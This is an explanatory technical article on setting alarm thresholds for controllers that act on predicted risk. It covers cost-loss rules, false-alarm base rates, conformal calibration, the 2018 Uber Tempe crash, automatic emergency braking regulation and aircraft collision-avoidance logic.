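# Controllers that act on forecast risk: warning thresholds, false alarms and missed hazards

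## What a proactive controller is and how its threshold is set

A proactive controller intervenes in a running machine or program when predicted risk crosses a threshold, without waiting for a violation. Examples include automatic emergency brakes in cars, collision-avoidance systems in aircraft, and the monitors that some engineers attach to robots and to agents built on large language models (LLMs). A reactive rule, by contrast, depends only on the present state and triggers once a violation has happened or is about to.

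*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between reactive and proactive monitors with a household robot. The robot has put water on to boil when its owner asks it to fetch a package from the porch. For safety, it must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A reactive monitor detects the problem only when the ten minutes are up, and by then the pot may have boiled dry. A proactive monitor tracks the stove, the robot's location and the time elapsed, estimates how likely a violation has become, and acts while action can still help. It can call the robot back, switch the stove off remotely or ask a person to step in.

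The controller repeatedly observes the state, forecasts risk, compares the forecast with a threshold, and either intervenes or carries on. The forecast is a numerical risk score, often an estimated probability. The trigger threshold is the value of that score at which the controller intervenes. It can intervene by issuing a warning, stopping the system completely, or using a shield, a component that replaces a risky action with a safer one before the system executes it.

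A higher threshold can make a controller laxer or stricter, depending on what its score measures, so published figures are easy to misread. If the score is a probability of harm, a higher threshold is laxer because the controller tolerates more risk before it acts. Wang and colleagues' monitor instead uses a probability model fitted to past runs to estimate the chance of staying safe, and it fires when that chance drops below the threshold, so a higher threshold is stricter.

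### Four outcomes and what they cost

At each check, the controller either fires or does not, and a hazard either would or would not have followed without intervention, which gives four possible outcomes. Let C be the loss from intervening and L the loss if the hazard strikes without intervention.

| | Hazard would have followed | No hazard would have followed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller fires | Hit: C, plus any harm it could not avert | False alarm: C |
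| Controller does not fire in time | Missed detection: L | Correct rejection: 0 |

Once a car has braked, nobody can observe whether it would otherwise have collided. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, therefore define danger by the state the system would reach without a warning. Measuring that requires a simulator or recorded runs in which the controller was switched off.

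The oldest rule for choosing a threshold comes from weather forecasting. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, derive it from Aesop's fable. Suppose a cry costs the village C and a wolf that comes without warning costs it L. If the boy believes a wolf is present with probability p, staying silent costs pL on average, so he should cry whenever p exceeds C/L. In their example, C is $60 (six villagers each lose an hour worth $10) and L is $600 (three sheep worth $200 each), so the threshold is 10%. Up to 90% of the boy's cries could then be false alarms, and following the rule would still serve the village best.

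The fable assumes that the villagers save the whole flock if they come. Most interventions avert only part of the harm. Bischiniotis, van den Hurk and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods*, allow for this by charging a correct alarm with the cost of acting plus the damage that remains. Write e for the share of the harm that acting now would avert. Then:

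- not acting costs pL on average;
- acting costs C + (1 − e)pL;
- acting is cheaper when epL > C, that is, when p > C/(eL).

If a hazard causes a loss of L = 1000, intervening adds a loss of C = 10 in the same unit, and the intervention averts a fraction e = 0.5 of the harm, the threshold is 10/(0.5 × 1000) = 0.02. A higher threshold would tolerate more risk. When the forecast probability p is 0.05, the expected loss is 10 + 25 = 35 with intervention and 50 without it. When p is 0.01, the expected loss is 15 with intervention and 10 without it, so the controller should not intervene. An intervention that averts only a tenth of the harm needs p above 0.10, and one that averts a hundredth never reduces the expected loss.

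The rule needs a calibrated score, so that hazards follow in 2% of the cases scored 0.02. It also minimises the average loss, and *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) shows how much that choice affects the best false-alarm rate. In its example, a hazard occurs on one day in thirty, and protection costs a tenth of the loss it prevents. The average monthly loss is lowest when the system gives false alarms on 8% of the safe days. For a user who is more concerned about the worst months, and so minimises a high quantile of the monthly loss, the best rate is 23%.

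### Waiting for a better forecast

The threshold C/(eL) comes from comparing acting now with never acting, but a real controller can also wait and check again. As the hazard gets nearer, the forecast becomes more certain and p moves towards 0 or 1, but the lead time (the time between the trigger and the moment the hazard would occur) gets shorter and e falls with it.

If L is still 1000 and C is still 10, with p = 0.03 and e = 0.5 for action taken now, the average loss is 10 + 15 = 25 with intervention and 30 without it, so p is above the threshold. Now suppose that one more second of observation would settle whether the hazard is real, but e would drop to 0.2. The controller would then intervene only in the 3% of cases that need it, with a loss of 10 + 800 in each, for an average of 24.3. This is slightly less than 25, so the controller should wait. If e would drop to 0.1 instead, the average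 loss from waiting would be 27.3, and the controller should act at once. Intervening is not worthwhile when p is below C/(eL). Above that threshold, the choice between acting and waiting depends on how fast the forecast improves compared with how fast the intervention loses effectiveness.

Bischiniotis and colleagues studied a case of this kind using river forecasts for Akokoro in Uganda, issued up to 14 days ahead. The intervention was a ring of sandbags, which takes days to build. The forecasts detected about the same number of floods at any lead time up to four days, and fewer beyond that. Four days was enough to protect the whole area from small floods, and for these the system was most valuable when it triggered four to five days ahead. Medium floods need a higher dike, so the best lead time was seven days, even though the forecast was poorer. The case is idealised, because it covers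 only 21 small and 16 medium floods and uses the forecasting model's own day-zero river flow in place of measured flow.

They also tried splitting the intervention into two stages. A weak forecast at 14 days triggers cheap preparation, such as training volunteers, and a firmer forecast later triggers work on the dike. Even uncertain long-range forecasts gained value this way. The same logic favours a controller with graded responses, with a low threshold for a mild step such as easing off the throttle and a higher one for an emergency stop.

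### Rare hazards and repeated checks

The base rate is the fraction of the controller's checks that precede a hazard. When it is low, even an accurate controller produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that one check in 10,000 precedes a hazard, and that the controller detects 99% of hazards and fires on 1% of safe checks. In a million checks, it catches 99 of the 100 hazards and also fires on 9,999 of the 999,900 safe checks. Of its 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, which is just under 1%.

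"False-alarm rate" can mean the share of safe checks that set off an alarm, which is 1% here, or the share of alarms that are false, which is 99%. Stephenson uses the first meaning, and Roulston and Smith use the second.

Under the cost rule, with L = 1000, C = 10 and e = 0.5, an intervention is worthwhile only if the probability of a hazard is above 2%, but after an alarm from this controller it is only 0.98%. Over the million checks, the harm without any controller comes to 100,000. With the controller, which detects 99% of hazards, the total loss rises to about 151,000: roughly 101,000 for interventions, 49,500 for the half of the harm that the hits could not avert, and 1,000 for the single miss. Better detection would not solve this, since there is only one hazard left to catch. In Stephenson's formula for the expected loss, the rarer the hazard, the more the loss depends on the false-alarm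 rate and the less on the hit rate, even when a timely intervention averts all the harm. For half of the alarms to be real, the controller would have to fire on only about one safe check in 10,000 while keeping its detection rate.

False alarms also accumulate over a single run. If a controller has a 1% false-alarm rate per check and makes 200 independent checks, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Reducing that probability to 5% would require a rate of about 0.026% per check. Real checks a fraction of a second apart are rarely independent, and one spurious peak in the score may span several of them. The true probability is therefore usually lower than the formula gives, though still far above 1%.

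Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, report how many false alarms such rates produce on the road. Their system uses a roof-mounted microphone array to detect vehicles hidden behind buildings at blind junctions, and it warns the driver but does not brake. They set the threshold (higher is laxer) so that the share of short windows of hazard-free audio that raised an alarm stayed within a budget. Budgets of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 led to 58, 107 and 262 false alarms an hour.

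Raising the budget from 0.02 to 0.05 increased detection from 88% to 93% of the hidden approaches and the mean lead time from 1.69 to 2.15 seconds before the vehicle came into view. But the hourly false-alarm rates are based on 0.103 hours of hazard-free audio, a little over six minutes. A single alarm in that time counts as 9.7 an hour, so the three rates represent about 6, 11 and 27 actual alarms, and Xu and Sankar's 95% interval for the middle rate runs from 19 to 214 an hour. The headline comparison, 42% fewer false alarms than an earlier acoustic method at equal detection, is based on about 11 alarms against 19. The study is convincing evidence that small per-window budgets produce many false alarms an hour, but much weaker evidence of how many.

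### What false alarms do to the people who receive them

So far, the only consequence of a false alarm has been the cost C. In a model by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford, a false alarm also makes people less likely to respond to the next one. Paté-Cornell (1986), in *Warning Systems in Risk Management*, combined models of the signal, of how people respond given their memory of earlier alerts, and of the consequences, and chose the threshold that does best over all three together. Paté-Cornell (2004), in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, gives the example of a smoke alarm, which people switch off if it is too sensitive and which sounds after the fire has spread too far if it is not sensitive enough. The right threshold is one that people will still respond to and that leaves them enough time to do so.

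She argues that any such model needs at least three elements: how often the underlying phenomenon recurs and with what consequences, how readily people respond given the system's record of true and false alerts, and how well they can use the lead time. The C/(eL) rule already includes the first, as p and L, and the third, as e, but not the response rate. In her view, missed detections also reduce trust, so raising the threshold does not necessarily make the system more credible. She also holds that no calculation can replace a value judgement about how to weigh false alarms against missed detections.

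Roulston and Smith calculated how the public's response to warnings affects the best warning threshold. If people heed a warning with some fixed probability, the best threshold stays the same, because the benefit and the cost of warning shrink in proportion. It changes when compliance depends on the threshold itself, so they let compliance rise as warnings become rarer and more certain, and computed the threshold with the lowest expected cost. With C/L = 0.01, a public mildly intolerant of false alarms, and forecasts spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, the best threshold was about 0.30 instead of 0.01, and using it cut the expected cost by more than half. The gain falls below 5% when the event is rare and the public is very intolerant, because people then act only on near-certain forecasts, which are very rare. Roulston and Smith concede that how compliance varies with false alarms is poorly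 understood. Their result supports raising the threshold above C/L where people must choose to respond, but it doesn't establish by how much.

An automatic braking controller can brake without anyone's compliance, but like a smoke alarm, it works only if its owner leaves it switched on.

Paté-Cornell's work on the space shuttle shows why the choice of signal matters. In 1990 she and Paul Fischbeck put the risk of losing a shuttle through failure of its heat-shield tiles at about 1 in 1,000 per flight, using poorly bonded tiles as one of the signs of trouble. A NASA contractor later redid the analysis using tiles lost in flight. Only one had been lost in 68 flights, and the contractor's estimate was 1 in 3,000. Then two more tiles came off, and the estimate went back to about 1 in 1,000. Lost tiles were more closely linked to an accident than poorly bonded ones, but they were too rare to give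 a stable estimate, and a threshold on a score built from such events would have responded mostly to noise.

### Setting the threshold from past runs

Often nobody can estimate C or L, or the score is a raw neural network output rather than a probability. Engineers then choose a maximum acceptable rate for one kind of error and use past data to set the threshold. Split conformal prediction, a widely used way to do this, needs a calibration set of labelled past runs kept apart from training.

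*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a way to set the threshold that caps the false-alarm rate. The designer collects n safe runs and computes a score for each. For a maximum false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. The alarm fires when a new run's score exceeds the threshold, so here a higher threshold produces fewer alarms.

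With 99 safe runs and a budget of 5%, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95. If each run's score is its highest risk score, the threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 maxima. Using the maximum deals with the problem of repeated checks, because the budget then applies to the whole run, however many checks it contains. A 5% budget requires at least 19 safe runs, because with fewer the position is beyond the end of the list.

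If nothing distinguishes the new safe run from the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in their combined ranking, ties aside. It triggers an alarm only from the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This rate is valid even if the score is useless for predicting hazards, but a poor score leads to more missed detections, which this calibration does not limit.

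Luo and colleagues instead calibrate on dangerous cases, which caps the miss rate. This requires few cases, roughly 1/ε for a miss rate of ε. With 30 hazardous runs, for instance, a controller that fires at the lowest risk score found among them will miss a new hazardous run with probability at most 1 in 31, about 3%. The guarantee does not limit false alarms, and a system that always warns would satisfy it. Keeping false alarms rare requires a risk score that separates dangerous cases from safe ones, and more data on safe operation can help with that. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a warning system for a quadcopter learned from 25 unsafe flights in each of 20 repetitions, and including safe flights reduced false alarms while the guaranteed error rate held.

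The new case is called exchangeable with the calibration data when nothing distinguishes it from them. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) defines exchangeability to mean that reordering the calibration data and the new case leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This is a weaker condition than independence, and it gives a weaker guarantee. Each new case has a low chance of error, but errors may come in clusters. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to a single driver, who will seldom face more than one collision, and more to the operator of a large fleet, for whom many warnings could fail together.

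The first step of this argument fails under distribution shift, when a system meets conditions that differ from those of its training or calibration. If an aging sensor makes safe runs score higher than before, a new safe run is no longer equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. It ranks near the top far more often than one time in twenty, so the 5% figure no longer applies. Likewise, a cap on misses fails if the shift lowers the scores of hazardous runs. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) states that the guarantee requires exchangeable scores but not a correct predictive model, so the calibration scores must be representative of those at deployment.

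Part of the guarantee still holds after a shift of known size. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a correction that gives more weight to the calibration runs most like the new conditions, and a bound for gradual drift. Suppose the new conditions differ from those of all 99 runs by a total variation distance of 0.1, meaning that no event's probability has changed by more than ten percentage points. Without reweighting, the bound on false alarms rises from 5% to about 25%. In practice nobody knows the distance exactly, which is one reason to run sequential tests for change alongside the controller.

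Xu and Sankar found that a controller's threshold can transfer to a new junction better than its sound classifier does. When they set the threshold on four junctions and used it at a fifth, without changing the classifier, detection fell only from 88% to 86%, with 97 false alarms an hour. When they retrained the classifier without recordings from the fifth junction, detection fell to 76% and false alarms rose to 282 an hour. On recordings from a moving car, whose own noise masks the approaching vehicle, the controller detected 29% of the hazards using the calibrated threshold.

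## Automatic emergency braking: suppressed alarms and unneeded stops

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when its software forecasts a collision and the driver has not reacted. The simplest risk score is time to collision, the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary truck 40 metres away has a time to collision of 2 seconds. The controller brakes when the score falls below its threshold, so a higher threshold makes the car brake earlier.

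### The last moment to brake

A car at speed v that brakes with constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). At its original speed it would cover that distance in v/(2a) seconds, so it must begin braking before the time to collision falls below that value if it is to stop short of a stationary obstacle.

The table applies this to a car at 44 mph (19.7 m/s), using braking figures from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. Police found that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road. Its self-driving software limited deceleration to 0.71 g (7 m/s²) and jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, to 5 m/s³, so braking took 1.4 seconds to reach the 0.71 g limit.

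| Braking | Distance needed to stop | Time to collision when braking must start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 g, applied instantly | 21 m | 1.1 s |
| 0.71 g, applied instantly | 28 m | 1.4 s |
| 0.71 g, building up at 5 m/s³ | 41 m | 2.1 s |

Braking after that moment still reduces the harm. If a car going 44 mph starts braking at 0.92 g half a second before it would have hit the obstacle, it hits at about 32 mph instead.

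A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 1.5 metres in 1.1 seconds and 2.9 metres in 2.1 seconds. When the car has to start braking, she may still be in the next lane. The controller therefore has to predict that she will keep walking, and it will sometimes brake for someone who was about to stop at the edge of the lane.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had converted into a self-driving test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software did not brake for her. The NTSB reconstructed what it did from the car's own data:

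| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar, which measures distance with laser light) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
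| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

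Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions, so each time it reclassified the woman, it could not extrapolate her steady walk across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only from the observed movement of someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

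Uber had added the one-second "action suppression" because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the software gave no alert when the second began.

Hard braking was very unlikely after the suppression ended. The software classed a situation as an emergency when avoiding a collision would require more than 0.71 g of braking or more than the permitted jerk. After the suppression, it braked hard only if braking within those same limits could prevent the collision. A second's delay increases the braking needed to avoid an obstacle that stays in the car's path, so hard braking could follow only if the hazard had partly cleared. Otherwise, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually. The design ruled out maximum braking when it could only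 reduce the severity of an impact.

### What the suppression changed

The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the suppression began. If it had started braking then, within its limits on force and jerk, a rough calculation puts the impact speed at 31 to 35 mph instead of the actual 39. With the jerk limit at 20 m/s³, the value Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph. The car would have stopped in time only if it had braked at the full 0.92 g instantly, and then with less than two metres to spare.

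The suppression therefore made the car hit the pedestrian at a higher speed, and the braking limits did more harm. Neither explains why the software recognised the emergency so late. At 3.9 seconds before impact the car was 74 metres away, and steady braking at about 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in time. The suppression was triggered only when much harder braking was needed, so a correct forecast at that point would have prevented it. Uber later simulated the crash with revised software that kept an object's history when reclassifying it and allowed for people crossing mid-block. The company reported that the new version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her.

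Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and AEB, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and found that its AEB would have activated 1.4 seconds before impact. The AEB avoided the collision in 17 variations, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

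Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a standard car of the same model, and the car avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. They also cited research showing that people are bad at monitoring automation that seldom fails. Uber had relied on the operator to catch what its software missed, and about five months earlier it had cut the crew from two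 people to one.

The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression could be reasonable in a system still under development, where engineers expect false alarms. It objected to combining the suppression with a design that did not brake when braking could reduce the severity of a crash but not prevent it, and to doing so with the Volvo system switched off.

Uber afterwards removed the suppression, allowed braking to soften an impact and kept Volvo's system active. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. At 25 mph, a car braking at 0.71 g must start 0.8 seconds before a predicted collision to avoid it, compared with 1.4 seconds at 44 mph. Shorter forecasts are less prone to error, so the result is weak evidence about whether the old car needed the suppression at 45 mph.

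### Braking for nothing

Drivers call an AEB false alarm "phantom braking". A vehicle that stops without cause may be hit from behind or skid. In May 2023 the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into unneeded braking by certain Freightliner trucks. According to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*, the investigation covered 18 complaints, some of them about trucks that had come to a complete stop in a traffic lane. It was still open in late November 2026, without a finding on whether the trucks were defective.

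Truck drivers have told regulators that overpass shadows and guardrails on bends can set off the brakes. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a false activation on a snowy Michigan highway that made a truck jackknife and nearly hit the median. The magazine belongs to a drivers' association that opposes mandatory AEB on trucks, so it has an interest in reporting such cases. The 18 complaints are evidence that the fault occurs, but calculating a false-alarm rate would also require the number of trucks, the miles they covered and the share of drivers who complained.

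### The US braking standard

A regulator that requires AEB has to limit both errors. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA issued in May 2024, covers new cars and light trucks. As the lawyers Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, summarise it, a car must:

- avoid any contact with a vehicle ahead in its lane at speeds up to 62 mph;
- brake automatically for an imminent collision with a vehicle at speeds up to 90 mph;
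- detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake for them at speeds up to 45 mph.

NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

The standard also has two false-activation tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover trenches in the road, and in the other, it drives between two parked cars. The car fails if AEB adds 0.25 g or more to any braking by the driver. Braking at 0.25 g slows a car by about 5.5 mph each second, and lighter braking by AEB does not count as a false alarm.

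These tests can catch an obvious fault but cannot measure how often a car will brake falsely on the road. A system that braked for one steel plate in fifty would still pass ten runs in a row about 82% of the time. Real roads also have shadows, bends and bridges that neither test includes.

The no-contact requirement pushes the threshold the other way. At 62 mph, even a car that can brake at 0.92 g must start braking 1.5 seconds before the collision would occur, or 3.1 seconds before on a surface with half the grip. An attentive driver may still be planning to change lanes at that point, so automatic braking could interrupt a safe manoeuvre. This partly supports the complaint by John Bozzella, head of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main US carmakers' group, that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". He also argued that the rule would make cars more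 expensive without really improving safety.

The Alliance and several manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider in June 2024. That November, NHTSA clarified the requirements for warning signals, corrected an error in a pedestrian test and removed some redundant wording, but denied the other requests. The Alliance went to court in January 2025. It argued that avoiding a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph was unrealistic, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*. The court put the case on hold in February while the new administration reviewed the rule.

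On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving large manufacturers until September 2031 instead of September 2029 to comply with its automatic emergency braking rule, and small ones until September 2032. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a final rule, although several news reports described the proposal as an extension. Besides the new dates, FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* lists clearer tolerances for test speeds and a check that the system can detect its own malfunctions, neither of which would lower the required speeds.

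NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency was concerned that manufacturers might be unable to certify some cars and so be barred from selling them. It cited preliminary tests of 2025 models. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that AEB performed poorly in these tests at high speeds and in low light. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal an "unnecessary delay".

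The test results support the industry's claim that the standard is hard to meet. They give weaker support to its claim about frustrated drivers, because failing to brake in the dark is a missed detection rather than a false alarm. NHTSA has asked for data on the dangers of unexpected braking, according to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*. Measuring false alarms per mile on the same cars as the missed detections would show how much unneeded braking comes with each gain in detection.

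### Forecasts that look further ahead

Time to collision ignores vehicles outside the car's path, even if they are about to enter it or are blocking the way out. *iPrism* (Cui, Jha and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a score based on escape routes, the trajectories the car could safely follow over a short horizon. The software computes these routes with and without the other vehicles. The score is the fraction of routes that the other vehicles eliminate, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), so a higher threshold would be laxer. A second component, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) with a penalty for aggressive intervention, brakes or accelerates to keep escape routes open.

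In 4,810 simulated dangerous scenarios, the new score gave an average lead time of 3.69 seconds, compared with 0.83 seconds for time to collision. The controller prevented 67.8% of the accidents that a baseline driving program failed to avoid, while one based on time to collision prevented 30.7%. Because Cui and colleagues built these scenarios to be dangerous, the figures do not show how often the controller would intervene in ordinary traffic. Some indirect evidence suggests that false alarms might be manageable, since more than 90% of the scores in a dataset of real driving were 0.02 or lower, while those in the simulated scenarios consistently exceeded 0.25.

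Accident-anticipation models learn to forecast accidents directly from dashcam video. The model in *Predict and Resist* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of an accident at every frame and raises an alarm when that probability reaches a threshold. Training rewards correct predictions, especially early ones, and penalises wrong ones. Liu and colleagues measured the lead time averaged over all thresholds and the average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct as the threshold is lowered to catch more accidents.

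On one dataset, they varied the reward setting to see how earliness traded off against accuracy:

| Reward setting | Average precision | Mean lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1× | 96.2% | 4.47 s |
| 1× | 95.7% | 4.60 s |
| 10× | 93.6% | 4.77 s |
| 50× | 92.7% | 4.70 s |

Going from 1× to 50× gained a tenth of a second, or two frames of video, but lowered average precision by three percentage points. Of the dataset's 1,201 clips, 1,087 show accidents, so if the test clips have the same mix, a system that raised an alarm on every clip would be right about 90.5% of the time. The three-point drop would then erase more than half of the model's advantage over such a system. In ordinary driving, where accidents are far rarer, a much larger share of the same model's alarms would be false.

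Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to premature alarms caused by too much emphasis on early prediction. Their formula makes this explanation doubtful. A correct prediction at time t receives a reward of e^(−t/τ), and they list τ as the quantity they scaled. Increasing τ makes the reward fade more slowly, which raises the reward for late predictions more than for early ones. The experiment shows that accuracy and lead time do not always improve together, but it does not cleanly isolate the effect of rewarding early predictions.

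A test on another dataset shows that lead time alone can be misleading. When Liu and colleagues removed the part of the training objective that ties the model's predictions to actual accidents, the resulting model had the longest lead time in the study, 5.00 seconds, and an average precision of 33.3%. The clips are five seconds long and a third of them show accidents, so a system that sounded the alarm at the start of every clip would get the same scores.

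## Aircraft collision avoidance: thresholds computed from costs

Airliners carry a controller whose risk score closely resembles the time to collision used in cars. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates their range, bearing and altitude from the replies. It estimates the time until the aircraft are closest by dividing the range by the closing speed. For two airliners 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 800 knots, this time is 22.5 seconds. TCAS alerts the pilots when the time falls below a threshold, so a higher threshold produces earlier alerts.

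Engineers set the TCAS thresholds by hand. In TCAS's intended successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), a computer works out when to alert, based on the costs assigned to a near-collision and to an alert.

### How TCAS II decides

TCAS normally issues a traffic advisory first. The pilots hear "Traffic, traffic" and see the other aircraft highlighted on a display, so they can look for it and prepare to manoeuvre. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or keep to a certain vertical speed, but never to turn.

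The US Federal Aviation Administration gives thresholds of 20 to 48 seconds for a traffic advisory and 15 to 35 seconds for a resolution advisory. Both thresholds rise with altitude because aircraft flying low near an airport routinely pass close to one another, so early alerts there would mostly be false.

Time alone is a poor guide when aircraft converge slowly. Two aircraft half a mile apart and closing at 10 knots are three minutes from meeting by this measure, but a turn by either could bring them together in well under half a minute. TCAS therefore also applies a minimum distance, between 0.2 and 1.1 nautical miles for a resolution advisory. It runs a similar test on the vertical gap. It withholds the resolution advisory if the aircraft are on course to pass far enough apart horizontally.

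*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how TCAS then chooses a manoeuvre. TCAS simulates a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after 5 seconds and then accelerates at 0.25 g. It picks the direction that gives more separation, and then the gentlest vertical speed that gives enough. With that response, a level aircraft told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute gains about 210 feet in 15 seconds and 710 feet in 35. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that the aircraft do not both climb or both descend.

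Pilots usually carry out a resolution advisory themselves, although the autopilot can fly it on some Airbus aircraft. They must normally follow the advisory even if it contradicts an air traffic controller. According to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS had directed one to climb and the other to descend. The first pilot followed a controller's instruction to descend and the second followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting that one pilot was not complying and directing the other to climb. The TCAS rules relied on a single predicted response from each pilot. The FAA later introduced Version 7.1 of TCAS, which improves the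 logic for reversing an advisory when one aircraft follows another up or down.

### Alerts in normal traffic

In more than four years of US monitoring data reported by Kochenderfer and colleagues, most resolution advisories came during normal, safe operations. Pilots were flying by sight with 500 feet of vertical separation in 51% of cases. Another 15% occurred in airport traffic patterns, 12% on approaches to parallel runways and 6% where controllers were keeping aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically. These percentages are shares of all advisories, so they don't measure how likely a safe encounter is to trigger one.

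An unneeded climb or descent can create a conflict with a third aircraft and adds to the workload of pilots and controllers. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that some operators had to turn off resolution advisories for parallel approaches because TCAS interrupted them so often.

### From rules to a table of costs

ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of decisions under uncertainty. It has four parts:

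- **States** describe the situation, including the aircraft's relative altitude, their speeds and the time left before a possible collision.
- **Actions** are the available advisories, including no advisory.
- **Transition probabilities** give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action.
- **Costs** are large for a near mid-air collision and small for an alert, with further charges for reversing an advisory or strengthening it to demand a faster climb or descent.

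A computer finds the actions that minimise the expected total cost by dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards. For one second before that moment, it calculates the expected cost of each action in every state, then records the action with the lowest expected cost and that cost. It then moves back one second at a time, using the costs it has just recorded to value the states that might follow. This takes account of every possible sequence of states without listing them all.

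In 2012 the model needed up to 10 million states, and a desktop computer could solve it in about 10 minutes, producing a table of about 300 megabytes that could be stored on an aircraft. Once a second, the onboard system estimates where the aircraft are and how uncertain that estimate is, and uses the table to choose an advisory. The threshold is now the boundary between states in which alerting has the lowest expected cost and states in which not alerting does.

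### A two-step example

Suppose two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and there is a 10% chance that they are on a collision course. The system can alert now or wait for one more observation, which will show whether they are. A near-collision costs 1,000 and an alert costs *c*. If the aircraft are on a collision course, the chance of a near-collision is 1% after an early alert, 5% after a late one and 50% with no alert.

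Dynamic programming starts with the second decision. If the observation confirms a collision course, a late alert has an expected cost of *c* + 50, compared with 500 for silence, so the system should alert if *c* is below 450. If the aircraft are not on a collision course, silence has zero cost.

With those values known, the first decision is between alerting now, at *c* + 0.1 × 10, and waiting, at 0.1 × (*c* + 50).

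| Cost of an alert | Expected cost of alerting now | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.2 | Alert now |
| 10 | 11 | 6 | Wait |

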